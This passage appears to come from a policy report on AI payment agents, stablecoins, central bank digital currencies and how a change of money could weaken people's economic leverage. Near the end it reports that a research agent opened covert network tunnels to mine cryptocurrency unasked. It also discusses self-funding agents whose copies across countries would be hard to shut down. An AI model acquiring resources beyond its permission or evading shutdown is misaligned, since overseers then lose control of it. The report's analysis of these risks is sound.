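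On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14178, which bars federal agencies from establishing, issuing or promoting a CBDC. The order's stated reasons are that a CBDC would threaten financial stability, individual privacy and US sovereignty.

The concern about stability is reasonable because, in a panic, depositors or their payment agents could move money from any bank into a digital dollar within seconds. A holding limit greatly reduces this danger but also makes the currency less useful.

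How private a central bank digital currency is depends on its design. A government that ran every wallet could see every purchase. Under the plan for a digital euro, the Eurosystem would see balances and payments only under pseudonyms, and offline payments would be almost as private as cash. A later government might change that design. But x402 payments are hardly private either, since anyone can inspect them on a public blockchain.

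The sovereignty argument is the weakest, because a digital dollar would add to the money the state itself issues. The United States can do without one more easily than other countries, since private dollar tokens keep the dollar in use. But it gives up some seigniorage and a public alternative if a large issuer fails. A later president could revoke the order.

### Tokenized reserves and Project Agorá

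Central banks can also improve the money that banks use among themselves by tokenizing reserves, which means recording ordinary central bank reserves on a programmable platform. Software on the platform can make a payment conditional, for example by releasing payment for a bond only when the bond changes hands. Households and payment agents would use tokenized bank deposits instead of holding these reserves, and banks would settle those deposits with each other in reserves.

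The BIS calls its version of this idea a unified ledger, a common venue for several kinds of tokenized money. Project Agorá, a prototype for payments between countries, involves eight central banks and more than 40 regulated institutions, according to the BIS's *The path to the next-generation monetary and financial system* (2026). Bank deposits in all the participating currencies share one ledger, while each jurisdiction's central bank money stays on a separate ledger.

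Under such a design, a London firm could pay a Tokyo supplier £10,000, at 200 yen to the pound, as follows:

1. The firm's bank cancels £10,000 of the firm's deposit tokens on the shared ledger.
2. On the British reserve ledger, £10,000 moves from the firm's bank to a bank that deals in currencies.
3. On the Japanese reserve ledger, the dealer's bank pays 2 million yen to the supplier's bank.
4. The supplier's bank creates 2 million yen of deposit tokens for the supplier.

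The platform completes all four steps or none, so nobody pays pounds and then waits for yen. The banks settle in central bank money, and the supplier receives a bank deposit in yen. In a USDC payment, both firms would instead use a third country's currency.

The Eurosystem has a related project, Pontes, for large payments and securities. The Eurosystem planned to use it to settle transactions on distributed ledgers in central bank money from September 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ECB warns digital money must evolve to preserve financial stability*.

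Payment agents also need money that works at night and on weekends. FedNow, which the Federal Reserve opened in July 2023, and the Eurosystem's instant payment service already settle payments between banks around the clock. If every bank and issuer had used such a service when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Circle could have kept redeeming USDC that weekend from its cash at sound banks. It still could not have reached its $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank, and would have had to wait for markets to open before selling Treasury bills.

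Tokenized deposits are not yet ready for agents. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 meeting of lawyers and payment specialists, who pointed out that banks would have to let customers delegate spending authority to software and that one bank's deposit tokens cannot yet interact with another's. Some participants also argued that agent payments cannot grow much if everything settles in dollars, and called for regulated money on blockchains in several currencies. A group of European banks is developing a euro stablecoin, which would keep the euro in use as a unit of account even if it replaced some euro deposits.

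Agorá depends on many countries agreeing about law, access and technical standards, so it could easily arrive after agents have adopted USDC. If it succeeded, it would also make it easier to move out of weak currencies. If Nigeria joined such a platform, the Lagos trader could keep its money in naira until it paid a foreign seller, but it could just as easily convert all its naira into dollars.

### American rules for stablecoin issuers

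The GENIUS Act is meant to make private dollar tokens safe, not to stop people using them. From 18 January 2027, only licensed companies may issue payment stablecoins in the United States, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Foreign issuers must follow separate rules if they want American platforms to trade their tokens.

The Act's limits on reserve assets protect holders from losses on long-term bonds like those that hurt Silicon Valley Bank. Issuers may buy Treasury debt only if it matures within 93 days. If interest rates rise by one percentage point, a 93-day bill loses about a quarter of a percent of its value, while a ten-year bond loses about 8 percent.

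Issuers are also not allowed to pay holders interest for keeping or using a token. This gives savers less reason to move money out of banks, which limits displacement by private issuers. But the ban covers only issuers, so a crypto exchange could receive part of an issuer's income and pass it on to customers. A customer with $10,000 of tokens would earn $350 a year from a 3.5 percent "reward" and might not care whether the issuer or the exchange paid it.

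The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addressed this loophole in its draft rule. The draft would presume that certain payments through partners evade the ban unless the issuer shows otherwise. The law firm Steptoe notes that the OCC intended to handle other suspicious arrangements case by case. Companies may argue that Congress never gave the OCC this power over firms that issue no tokens, according to MoFo's *OCC Proposed Rule Implementing the GENIUS Act*.

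American regulators missed the GENIUS Act's July 2026 deadline for writing stablecoin rules. In September the head of the OCC hoped to finish the agency's rules by November and begin processing applications in the new year (PYMNTS's *OCC Races the Clock to Finish GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules*). The OCC has since issued its final rule, but several other agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, still have rules to write.

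The CLARITY Act, a broader bill on crypto markets, could change the treatment of rewards again. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025, and MoFo noted in March 2026 that the bill could override the OCC's approach if enacted. If Congress does not finish the bill before newly elected members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

The American law that controls private issuers in the United States could speed up the replacement of local currencies by dollar tokens in other countries, including Nigeria. A dollar token with sound reserves, clear redemption rights and a federal license is a better substitute for naira than a less reliable token would be.

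### What happens when a foreign token reaches the European cap

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) also requires full backing and forbids interest, and it adds a cap on the use of foreign-currency tokens for payments. The cap applies when everyday payments with a token inside one currency area, such as the euro area, average more than 1 million transactions and €200 million a day over a quarter. Buying or selling the token on a crypto exchange generally does not count.

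Suppose USDC payments between people and firms in the euro area reach 1.5 million transactions and €250 million a day:

1. Circle's European company must stop issuing USDC. Existing tokens remain valid, and holders can still spend or redeem them.
2. Within 40 working days, the company must give its supervisor a plan to bring payments back below the cap. It might charge a fee on payments or ask large merchants to switch to a euro token.
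3. The company may resume issuing only after the supervisor has evidence that payments have fallen.

The cap slows the growth of a foreign token but does not remove it from circulation. It could miss some tokens held in Europe, because Circle issues the same USDC from the United States and Europeans can receive those tokens from abroad. The supervisor would also need to know which wallets belong to people in the euro area, which a public blockchain does not record.

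These thresholds do not fit agent payments well. In its busiest week of 2026, x402 carried about 1.2 million payments a day, worth only about $53,000 a day. Even if all of them had taken place inside the euro area, they would have exceeded the limit on number but not the limit on value. MiCA joins the two limits with "and", so the most natural reading is that a token must exceed both. At that week's average of about four cents each, agents would have to make more than 4 billion payments a day to reach €200 million. A German agent's payment to an American data seller would not count, because it would leave the currency area.

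MiCA gives central banks another power that may be more useful. If the ECB concludes that a foreign-currency token threatens monetary sovereignty, the control of interest rates or the smooth running of payments, supervisors must limit how much of it the issuer can issue or set a minimum size for each token. A minimum of €10, for example, would end one-cent purchases in that token. Europe could use this power before a token reached the cap, but doing so would cut European firms off from sellers who accept only that token.

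These rules can do little about bitcoin, which has no issuer to license or stop. Regulators can supervise the exchanges that sell it, but they can't control its supply.

### Checking an agent before it pays

Singapore's central bank has proposed checking each action an AI agent proposes before any money moves. It published the plan, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, in July 2026 with eight companies, including Circle, Visa, Mastercard and JPMorganChase. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes the plan's four parts: an identity record for the agent, a store of the rules that apply to it, an engine that compares each proposed action with those rules, and a log of every decision.

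Suppose a Singapore bank offers an agent to a customer who allows it to spend up to S$100 a day, in Singapore dollars only. The engine could decide in four ways:

- It carries out a S$5 purchase automatically.
- It carries out a S$90 purchase but flags it for later review.
- It holds a S$400 purchase until the customer approves it.
- It refuses a payment in bitcoin.

The plan is not binding. The central bank told parliament in August that its general guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalizing, would cover such agents.

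*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), explains why the software that checks payments should follow fixed rules. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and a completed payment often can't be reversed. The note therefore divides the process into three layers. First, the model interprets what the user wants, compares offers and proposes a payment. Ordinary software then checks the proposal against the mandate, the law and lists of suspicious payees. Finally, the payment system settles whatever passed the check, without reinterpreting it.

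With this separation, a model with a strong bias toward bitcoin cannot spend any if the second layer allows only Singapore dollars. The second layer is less useful for checking the agent's judgment. It can confirm that a purchase costs S$90 and that the seller is on an approved list, but not that the customer needed what the agent bought.

Davidovic and Tourpe also consider human approval and emergency stops. Requiring approval for large payments catches some mistakes, but the delays can leave other firms waiting for money they need. A single switch that stopped every agent could also halt legitimate payments, and attackers would try to take control of it. They prefer several smaller controls that first slow activity and then contain it. During a bank run, for instance, a bank could limit withdrawals by agents without freezing its customers' cards.

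The Bundesbank asks for payment systems that work together, clear rules for decisions based on probabilities, and suitable oversight of the firms involved. It also worries that agent payments may come to rely on a few protocols and platforms, many of them from outside Europe. Part of its concern is who controls the layer where agents make decisions and gain access to payment systems. That control matters for currency competition because a company that sets the defaults for millions of wallets can choose USDC for all of them.

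### Who could enforce a naira-only mandate

A rule about currency is technically easy to check. Before it signs, a wallet can compare the token that an x402 seller asks for with the list in the mandate. It is harder to find someone who will do the check even if the trader does not want it.

| Who could perform the check | What they could do | What limits Nigeria's control |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian bank or licensed exchange | Refuse to pay or convert outside the mandate | Little, as long as the trader uses one |
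| Wallet developer | Block every currency not on the list | The developer may be abroad, and the trader can install other software |
| x402 facilitator | Refuse to submit the payment | It may be abroad, and the seller can choose another |
| Token issuer | Freeze the trader's address | It answers first to its home government |
| Seller | Price and accept only naira | Nigeria can inspect a Lagos shop but not a seller in São Paulo |

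Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable found a similar gap in current law. Regulators supervise financial firms, but much of the software for agent payments comes from companies they do not supervise. If banks alone had to carry out every check and pay for every failure, they might refuse to serve agents, which would give traders another reason to use private wallets. The participants also noted that no country has an established legal framework for giving an AI agent authority to pay, unless the agent counts as a legal person.

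Some participants expected merchants to decide which agents can buy from them. If so, Nigeria could require large domestic shops to accept only naira, whatever software the customer uses. It could not impose that requirement on a Brazilian data seller.

A mandate that "permits only naira" also needs to be more precise. The Lagos agent could hold only naira, buy four dollar tokens when the seller asks for them, and spend them a second later. Whether this complies depends on whether the rule covers the money the agent holds, the money it pays with or the currency of the seller's price. Nigeria's seigniorage and its influence over interest rates depend mainly on the money people hold. A rule that required agents to keep their balances in naira but allowed dollar payments would therefore protect much of what Nigeria stands to lose, and still let the trader buy foreign data.

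### Taxes, legal tender and limits on conversion

A government can also regulate the people and firms that own the money. The mildest measure is to accept taxes only in its own currency. This costs the state almost nothing, but Cambodia's experience suggests that it does little to make people save in that currency.

If a currency is legal tender, a creditor must accept it in payment of a debt, but a buyer and seller can usually agree beforehand to use another. A government can protect the local currency's role as the unit of account more directly by requiring shops to state prices in it. If the government also forces sellers to accept the local currency at an artificial exchange rate, people will spend that currency and hoard dollars, as Gresham's law predicts.

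A limit on conversion slows a flight from the currency. In the earlier example of a run on the naira, savers wanted $15 billion and exporters brought in $1 billion a week. If each of 20 million savers may buy only $50 a week, together they can buy at most $1 billion a week, which exporters can supply without the central bank using its reserves. Meeting the savers' demand then takes at least 15 weeks instead of one afternoon, which gives the government time to raise interest rates or borrow dollars.

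The same limit would stop a factory from buying a $50,000 machine, so the government has to grant exceptions, which can become very valuable. If the official rate is 1,500 naira to the dollar and the street rate is 1,800, permission to buy $1 million at the official rate is worth 300 million naira, or $200,000 at that rate. Officials who grant these exceptions may take bribes. Savers may also see a new limit as a sign of worse to come and rush to buy as many dollars as they still can.

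A bank can instantly apply a weekly purchase limit to every agent, but an agent can get around it by spreading purchases over accounts in the names of relatives or strangers. Limits therefore work only if banks and exchanges share records of who has bought what, which gives the state a detailed view of people's savings.

Some capital controls require exporters to sell their foreign earnings to local banks. Dollar tokens weaken this rule because a foreign customer's agent can pay an exporter's private wallet directly. Customs records can show that goods left the country without payment arriving at a bank, but software and data exports leave no such record.

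In February 2021 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks to close the accounts of customers who traded cryptocurrencies. Traders then dealt directly with each other. A buyer sent naira to a seller by ordinary bank transfer, and the seller released the tokens from a private wallet. To the bank, this looked like any other transfer between two people. The central bank dropped the policy in December 2023 and allowed banks to serve licensed crypto firms. The ban may have slowed the growth of crypto trading, but it did not stop the trading and moved much of it to places where regulators could not see it.

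**Georgia's return to the lari.** Starting in January 2017, Georgia required banks to make smaller loans to individuals in lari and subsidized borrowers who converted dollar mortgages into lari. It also required sellers to state prices in lari and banks to hold more reserves against foreign-currency funds. The foreign-currency share of loans fell from about two thirds at the end of 2016 to less than half by 2023.

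Georgia's rules worked better partly because they applied to banks, which the state could inspect, and left people a practical way to borrow in lari. Inflation was also moderate compared with countries where people abandon the national currency. The policy was only partly responsible, since large inflows from Russia strengthened the lari in 2022. The rules changed borrowing more than saving, and many Georgians still keep dollar deposits.

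### The United States, the euro area and a small high-inflation economy

The United States has the easiest task. Its main risk is displacement by private issuers, and it can license those issuers, choose their reserve assets and change the rules later. Even if payment agents use ever more dollar tokens, the Federal Reserve still sets dollar interest rates. The government also has little reason to limit conversion into its own currency. Its largest problem may be enforcing the ban on interest, because agents searching for the best return will find any issuer's partner that still pays it.

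The euro area has a trusted currency but depends on foreign companies for payments. A digital euro would reduce that dependence for household purchases, and MiCA could slow the spread of dollar tokens inside the bloc. Neither measure gives a European firm's agent a convenient way to hold euros and spend them a cent at a time. Tokenized deposits or a euro stablecoin could do that sooner than the digital euro, though private companies would issue the money. Strict conversion limits would do more harm than good, because few people want to switch from the euro to another currency.

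The main danger for a small country with 40 percent inflation is that foreign currency will displace its own, and most of the companies involved are abroad. It could ban a token, but the lost business would matter little to an issuer like Circle. It can still supervise local banks and exchanges, collect taxes in local money and run a fast, cheap payment system. A temporary limit on conversion could help it through a panic. Bringing inflation down would do more than any rule about agents, because if inflation stays at 40 percent, residents have good reason to evade all these rules, and payment agents will make evasion easier.

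Small countries could gain more control if the United States and the EU required stablecoin issuers to respect other countries' limits, for example by refusing to serve unlicensed exchanges in a country that asked for help. The BIS calls for international coordination on stablecoins, but the countries involved have different interests. Wider use of dollar tokens helps the US Treasury sell its debt, so the United States would have to give up some of that benefit to protect other countries' currencies.

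### The four kinds of action compared

| Action | How it works | Displacement it addresses | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better public money | Makes state money as fast and easy for software to use as tokens | Private-issuer; foreign-currency if the local money is sound | Billions for new systems; some loss of bank deposits | People ignore it, firms may not hold it, or it arrives too late |
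| Rules for issuers | Set reserves and redemption rights, ban interest, cap payments in foreign tokens | Private-issuer; foreign-currency where a cap applies | Less income for holders and fewer choices for buyers | Partners pay the interest, foreign tokens leak in, and bitcoin has no issuer |
| Rules for agents | Check identity, limits and permitted currencies before each payment | All three, if the mandate restricts currencies | Slower payments and more work for banks | Owners switch to private wallets or foreign software |
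| Rules for users | Require taxes and prices in local money, limit conversion and transfers abroad | Foreign-currency and non-state | Blocked trade, corruption and less privacy | Trade moves to private deals, especially when inflation stays high |

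## How a change of money could weaken human economic leverage

Governments that defend their currencies are mostly protecting their own powers. Ordinary people have a different kind of power, human economic leverage, which is their ability to shape economic outcomes because others need their work, purchases, savings, taxes or consent. A bakery needs workers and customers, a bank needs savers and a government needs taxpayers, so each has to offer people something in return. People could lose some of this leverage if payment agents traded mostly with each other, in money that no government controlled.

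### The argument and where it comes from

1. People have leverage because firms and governments need their work, purchases, savings and taxes.
2. AI agents may come to do much of the work, and to earn from and spend on each other.
3. Governments can control the money in this trade mainly where someone converts it into state money.
4. People and their governments would therefore lose influence over the economy.

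Most of this argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which holds that economies and states serve people largely because they need people to function. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. A consumer has money to buy coffee mainly because her work is useful. If AI systems did that work more cheaply, her wages would shrink, and so would her influence as a customer.

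Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes no argument about which currency AI systems would use. This report adds the claim about conversion into state money and the emphasis on savings. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, give the conversion claim some support. They find that nobody can generally freeze or reverse payments in a currency like bitcoin, so authorities act where people exchange it for ordinary money or goods, or where a company keeps the keys. The claim is much weaker for dollar tokens, because a government can regulate their issuer.

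Agents would also need a reason to give up bank money. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) consider crypto payments for agents promising, but conclude in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that supporters still need to show quantitatively that such payments work better than centralized systems.

### If agents spent 90 percent of their income on other agents

Suppose people pay AI agents $1 for a service. Agents spend 90 cents of every dollar they receive on other agents, and the remaining 10 cents goes to people as wages, profits and taxes. The first agent receives $1, its suppliers receive 90 cents, their suppliers receive 81 cents, and so on. If D is what people spend and s is the share that agents pass on to each other, the total is:

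Turnover = D ÷ (1 − s)

At 90 percent, $1 from people supports $10 of turnover. At 99 percent, it supports $100, so people's purchases make up 1 percent of agents' sales.

People can keep their influence even if their purchases become a small share of total sales, because every later sale depends on the first dollar they spend. If people halve their purchases, turnover also halves, however long the chain of suppliers. Ordinary trade works the same way, since a $4 coffee leads to sales by the café, the roaster, the shipper and the farmer that add up to more than $4. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that an economy run entirely by AI should produce what people want, as their purchases indicate.

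People lose leverage when somebody else's spending sets the trade in motion. Let A be this other spending, such as a new data center that a company builds out of its profits:

Turnover = (D + A) ÷ (1 − s)

| Share that agents spend on each other | Turnover if people spend $1 | Fall if people halve their spending | Turnover if others spend $9 more | Fall if people halve their spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
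| 50% | $2 | 50% | $20 | 5% |
| 90% | $10 | 50% | $100 | 5% |
| 99% | $100 | 50% | $1,000 | 5% |

A boycott is one-tenth as strong when others spend the extra $9, regardless of the share that agents pass on to each other.

The formula leaves out who controls the $9 that is reinvested. When turnover is $100 and agents pass on 90 percent, the other $10 leaves the chain as wages, profits and taxes. If human shareholders receive most of that $10 and reinvest $9, people still decide where the money goes, though perhaps very few of them. If agents reinvested the $9 and no owner could object, no person would decide. The formula is also based on people spending $1, which they can keep doing only while they have wages, profits or benefits.

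*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models spending among people and AI agents using a table of probabilities for where each one's money goes next. In some of its equilibria, the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones, so trade could in principle bypass people. But every agent in the model acts for itself, so the model also leaves out the agents' owners.

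### Taxation

A government that needs its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies with a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI, makes the same comparison but exaggerates by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Rentier states can keep their citizens comfortable, but those citizens have less power to insist on it.

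Governments can tax trade in dollar tokens more easily than trade in bitcoin. They can require token issuers and exchanges to identify customers, and an issuer can freeze the balance of a firm that refuses to pay. Bitcoin transfers are public too, but bitcoin has no issuer, so the tax office has to find the owner or wait until the owner converts the coins.

Some taxes do not depend on the currency used for payment. The tax in *Position* would apply to "tokens" in a different sense, the small pieces of text that AI models process. At a hypothetical rate of 10 cents per million tokens, a company whose models processed a trillion tokens would owe $100,000, whether its customers paid in dollars, naira or bitcoin.

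The rentier comparison also complicates the argument about money, because untaxable money could increase people's leverage over their government while they still have wages to tax. Suppose a government needs $100 billion a year and collects $80 billion from AI companies that trade in dollar tokens. It needs only $20 billion from its citizens. If the companies switched to bitcoin and evaded the tax, it would need all $100 billion from its citizens, who would be poorer but harder to ignore. Once people had no wages to tax, untaxable money would leave the government with little to give them.

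### Freezing and reversing payments

In October 2026 hackers robbed the crypto exchange Binance. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack*, reports that Circle froze $823 million of USDC and Tether froze more than 1.5 billion USDT, cutting estimated losses to between $3 billion and $4 billion. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, reports that the companies acted within hours and that some of the wallets they targeted did not belong to hackers.

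An issuer could stop a payment agent just as quickly, without waiting for it to convert anything into state money. At least for dollar tokens, this is a strong objection to the claim that public control begins at conversion. But anyone who wants a payment stopped has to persuade a company to act. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide, reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses in twelve months and froze over $2.24 billion. Tether has unblocked only 3.6 percent of the addresses it has ever blacklisted. This may be because most of the freezes were justified, or because appeals are very hard to win.

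A freeze also comes too late if the agent has already exchanged its tokens for bitcoin. Marino and Juels add that users can avoid controls by choosing lax exchanges or using mixers, which hide where coins came from.

With most crypto-assets other than stablecoins, a mistaken payment can be permanent. Marino and Juels describe an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong person. A stablecoin issuer can achieve nearly the same result by freezing the tokens, destroying them and creating new ones for the victim. Nobody can do either for Bitcoin users, so they depend on the recipient's goodwill or on a court that can find the recipient.

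### Interest rates, rescues and withdrawals

Agents that hold money only briefly give up almost no interest, so the central bank's rate matters mainly to borrowers. A company that borrows $1 billion to build a data center for those agents pays $10 million more a year if rates rise by one percentage point.

The Federal Reserve still influences the interest rate on a dollar loan even when all the borrower's customers pay in tokens, while lenders and borrowers set the rate on a bitcoin loan without a central bank. Builders have good reason to borrow in dollars for now, because they pay wages and electricity bills in dollars.

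Lending in a crisis gives a government bargaining power as well as a way to prevent a collapse. When the United States rescued its banks in 2008, the Treasury took shares in them and restricted their executives' pay. The Treasury could impose similar terms on a stablecoin issuer that ran short of dollars. A company that owed bitcoin would be harder to help, since a government could offer only coins that it held or dollars to buy them with, and so could demand less in return. But if most trade between agents relied on one issuer, that company might get a rescue on easy terms because its failure would do too much damage.

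Savers have leverage because banks need their deposits. Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits, including $60 million from households. If households withdraw half of their money to protest the bank's lending, the bank loses $30 million in deposits. If companies' agents supply $90 million and households only $10 million, the same protest removes $5 million.

Households that hold dollar tokens can put similar pressure on an issuer by redeeming them, because the issuer then loses the interest it earned on the assets backing them. Bitcoin has no issuer to redeem it. Holders can sell, and the price may fall, but other holders bear the loss and no company has to pay out.

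### Whether an agent can own money

The argument may seem to confuse spending money with owning it. The Lagos trader's agent spends the trader's USDC, and any seller's agent it pays collects the money for another firm. Gong (2026) makes the general point in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software may start a purchase, but the demand still comes from a person or institution, which remains the legal principal. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants agents to become the economic equals of humans, but accepts that today they cannot own assets and that somebody else always holds the bank account or the keys.

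The law mostly supports this objection. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) finds that under existing rules an "orphan" AI, one that operates without its creator's control, could not set up a corporation without legal persons to oversee it. Utah forbids courts and other public bodies to recognize AI as a legal person (Utah Code, *Legal personhood restricted*).

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists similar laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Tennessee, though in June The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still described Tennessee's as a bill. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would expressly bar AI from owning property.

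Scotland's Digital Assets Act of 2026 presumes that the person who can transfer a digital asset owns it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. That presumption favors whoever controls the key, but only if the controller is a person or a company.

These laws determine who owns money, but not always who can move it. Suppose a programmer dies and her agent has the only copy of the key to her bitcoin. Her heirs own the coins, but the agent can keep spending them. If she had left USDC instead, a court could order Circle to freeze it.

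Xu proposes going further, with closed loops in which agents sell services for cryptocurrency and use the proceeds to buy their own computing and electricity. Such an agent would not need anyone to pay its bills. It would still need a machine to run on, and a court could order the machine's owner to switch it off. Shutting the agent down would be much harder if copies of it ran in several countries.

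Marino and Juels report that an agent Alibaba researchers were developing opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, although no one had told it to. The incident is a warning that software may try to acquire money unasked, but it is still a long way from software that earns enough to keep itself running.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares ownerless agents with ships, which authorities can seize and sue when the owner is far away. To seize a ship, authorities must be able to reach it. They could likewise reach an agent's USDC through Circle and its computing through a data center, but not its bitcoin without the key.

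*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form called the "A-corp", a company that AI systems would manage but identifiable humans would have to own. Every contract or payment would need the company's digital certificate, so victims could trace it to the owners. If the company caused harm, a court could take its assets. The AI managers would therefore have a reason to obey the law, since they need money and computing to achieve anything. The threat of seizure would be more credible against an A-corp that held dollar tokens than against one that held bitcoin and kept the key secret.

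Even secure legal ownership may not preserve much influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shareholders have real leverage if they can dismiss an AI manager and demand a dividend, but much less if they approve whatever the manager proposes because no person could follow a million transactions a day.

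Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI systems spend without supervision. Public payment records cannot provide that figure.

### Leverage that passes to companies or to the United States

If people own the agents, the leverage that workers and savers lose may pass to other people. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that AI may favor ever larger pools of capital, with a few executives or AI agents making the decisions. Suppose a million workers each lose $1,000 in wages, and one shareholder gains the $1 billion as profit. People still hold all the money, but the million workers have less to bargain with.

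The choice of money affects which companies gain. Dollar tokens give power to their issuers, while bitcoin would favor large holders, exchanges and owners of computing power.

Dollar tokens would also strengthen the US government, which can regulate issuers and put pressure on foreign ones. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million of USDT in wallets linked to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). PDVSA was under American sanctions.

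An American may welcome the spread of dollar tokens, since voters in the United States have some say over sanctions and financial rules. Nigerians have no say in either, so if Lagos firms and their agents moved from naira to dollar tokens, most of the public control over their money would pass to Americans.

### Automation without a change of money

Automation could weaken people's leverage under any currency. Suppose AI agents did all the work in Nigeria and paid each other in naira. The central bank would keep all its powers, but people could not strike and would have no wages to spend or save. Now suppose agents paid each other only in bitcoin, but firms still needed people for most jobs. Workers could still strike for higher pay. On this comparison, people's leverage depends far more on whether anyone needs their work than on which money agents use.

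The choice of money would matter more after wages had fallen, because the government would then have to tax the owners of AI and pay people an income. Both are easier in money it can trace, freeze and issue. If the AI companies traded only in bitcoin and hid their profits, the government could still print naira and give it to everyone, but prices would soon rise unless it could also collect taxes or persuade the companies to sell for naira.

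A public income would not fully restore people's leverage either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that distributes AI wealth gains leverage over the people who depend on it.

People may also resist long before any of this happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. He finds it implausible that societies would slide toward catastrophe without serious conflict and organized opposition.

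The laws against AI personhood are a small example of such opposition. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, even though AI systems do not yet own money. People who dislike a token or an AI company can also boycott it or vote to tax it.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They recommend limits on the assets AI can own, but expect these to be stopgaps, because companies have a reason to evade a rule that makes them give up valuable business. A country that enforces strict limits may also fall behind one that doesn't. Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but opposition would have to last as long as automation stays profitable.

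### When private money protects people from their government

People benefit from a government's power over money only if they have some power over the government. Mexico and Pakistan forced depositors to convert their dollars at a bad rate. A government would find it much harder to take savings held in bitcoin if only the owner knew the key. Being able to leave a currency gives people leverage over the government that issues it.

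Political freedom can also depend on private money. In October 2020, Nigerians protested against police brutality. The Feminist Coalition, a women's group that supported them, turned to bitcoin donations after it lost access to its campaign bank account. The following month, Nigeria's central bank obtained a court order to freeze the accounts of twenty people and organizations linked to the protests. Monetary sovereignty and human leverage conflicted directly here, because the state used its control of the banks against citizens who wanted to change its behavior.

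Dollar tokens offer only partial protection. They would have kept the donations out of Nigerian banks, but the issuer could still have frozen them, and a foreign government could have asked it to. Bitcoin avoids both dangers, but its price is volatile. Someone who put $1,000 of rent money into it might have only $700 when the rent was due. Bitcoin also protects people who have savings and a phone far better than people who have neither.

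Bitcoin cannot protect a protester's payments from being blocked without also protecting a runaway agent's. Its network checks only that the signature on a payment matches the key, so it treats people and programs alike. If a government learned to block the agent's payments, it could block the protester's too. A country that wanted to preserve this protection for people while still controlling what software does would therefore have to regulate the companies that run agents and the data centers that house them, rather than people's own wallets.
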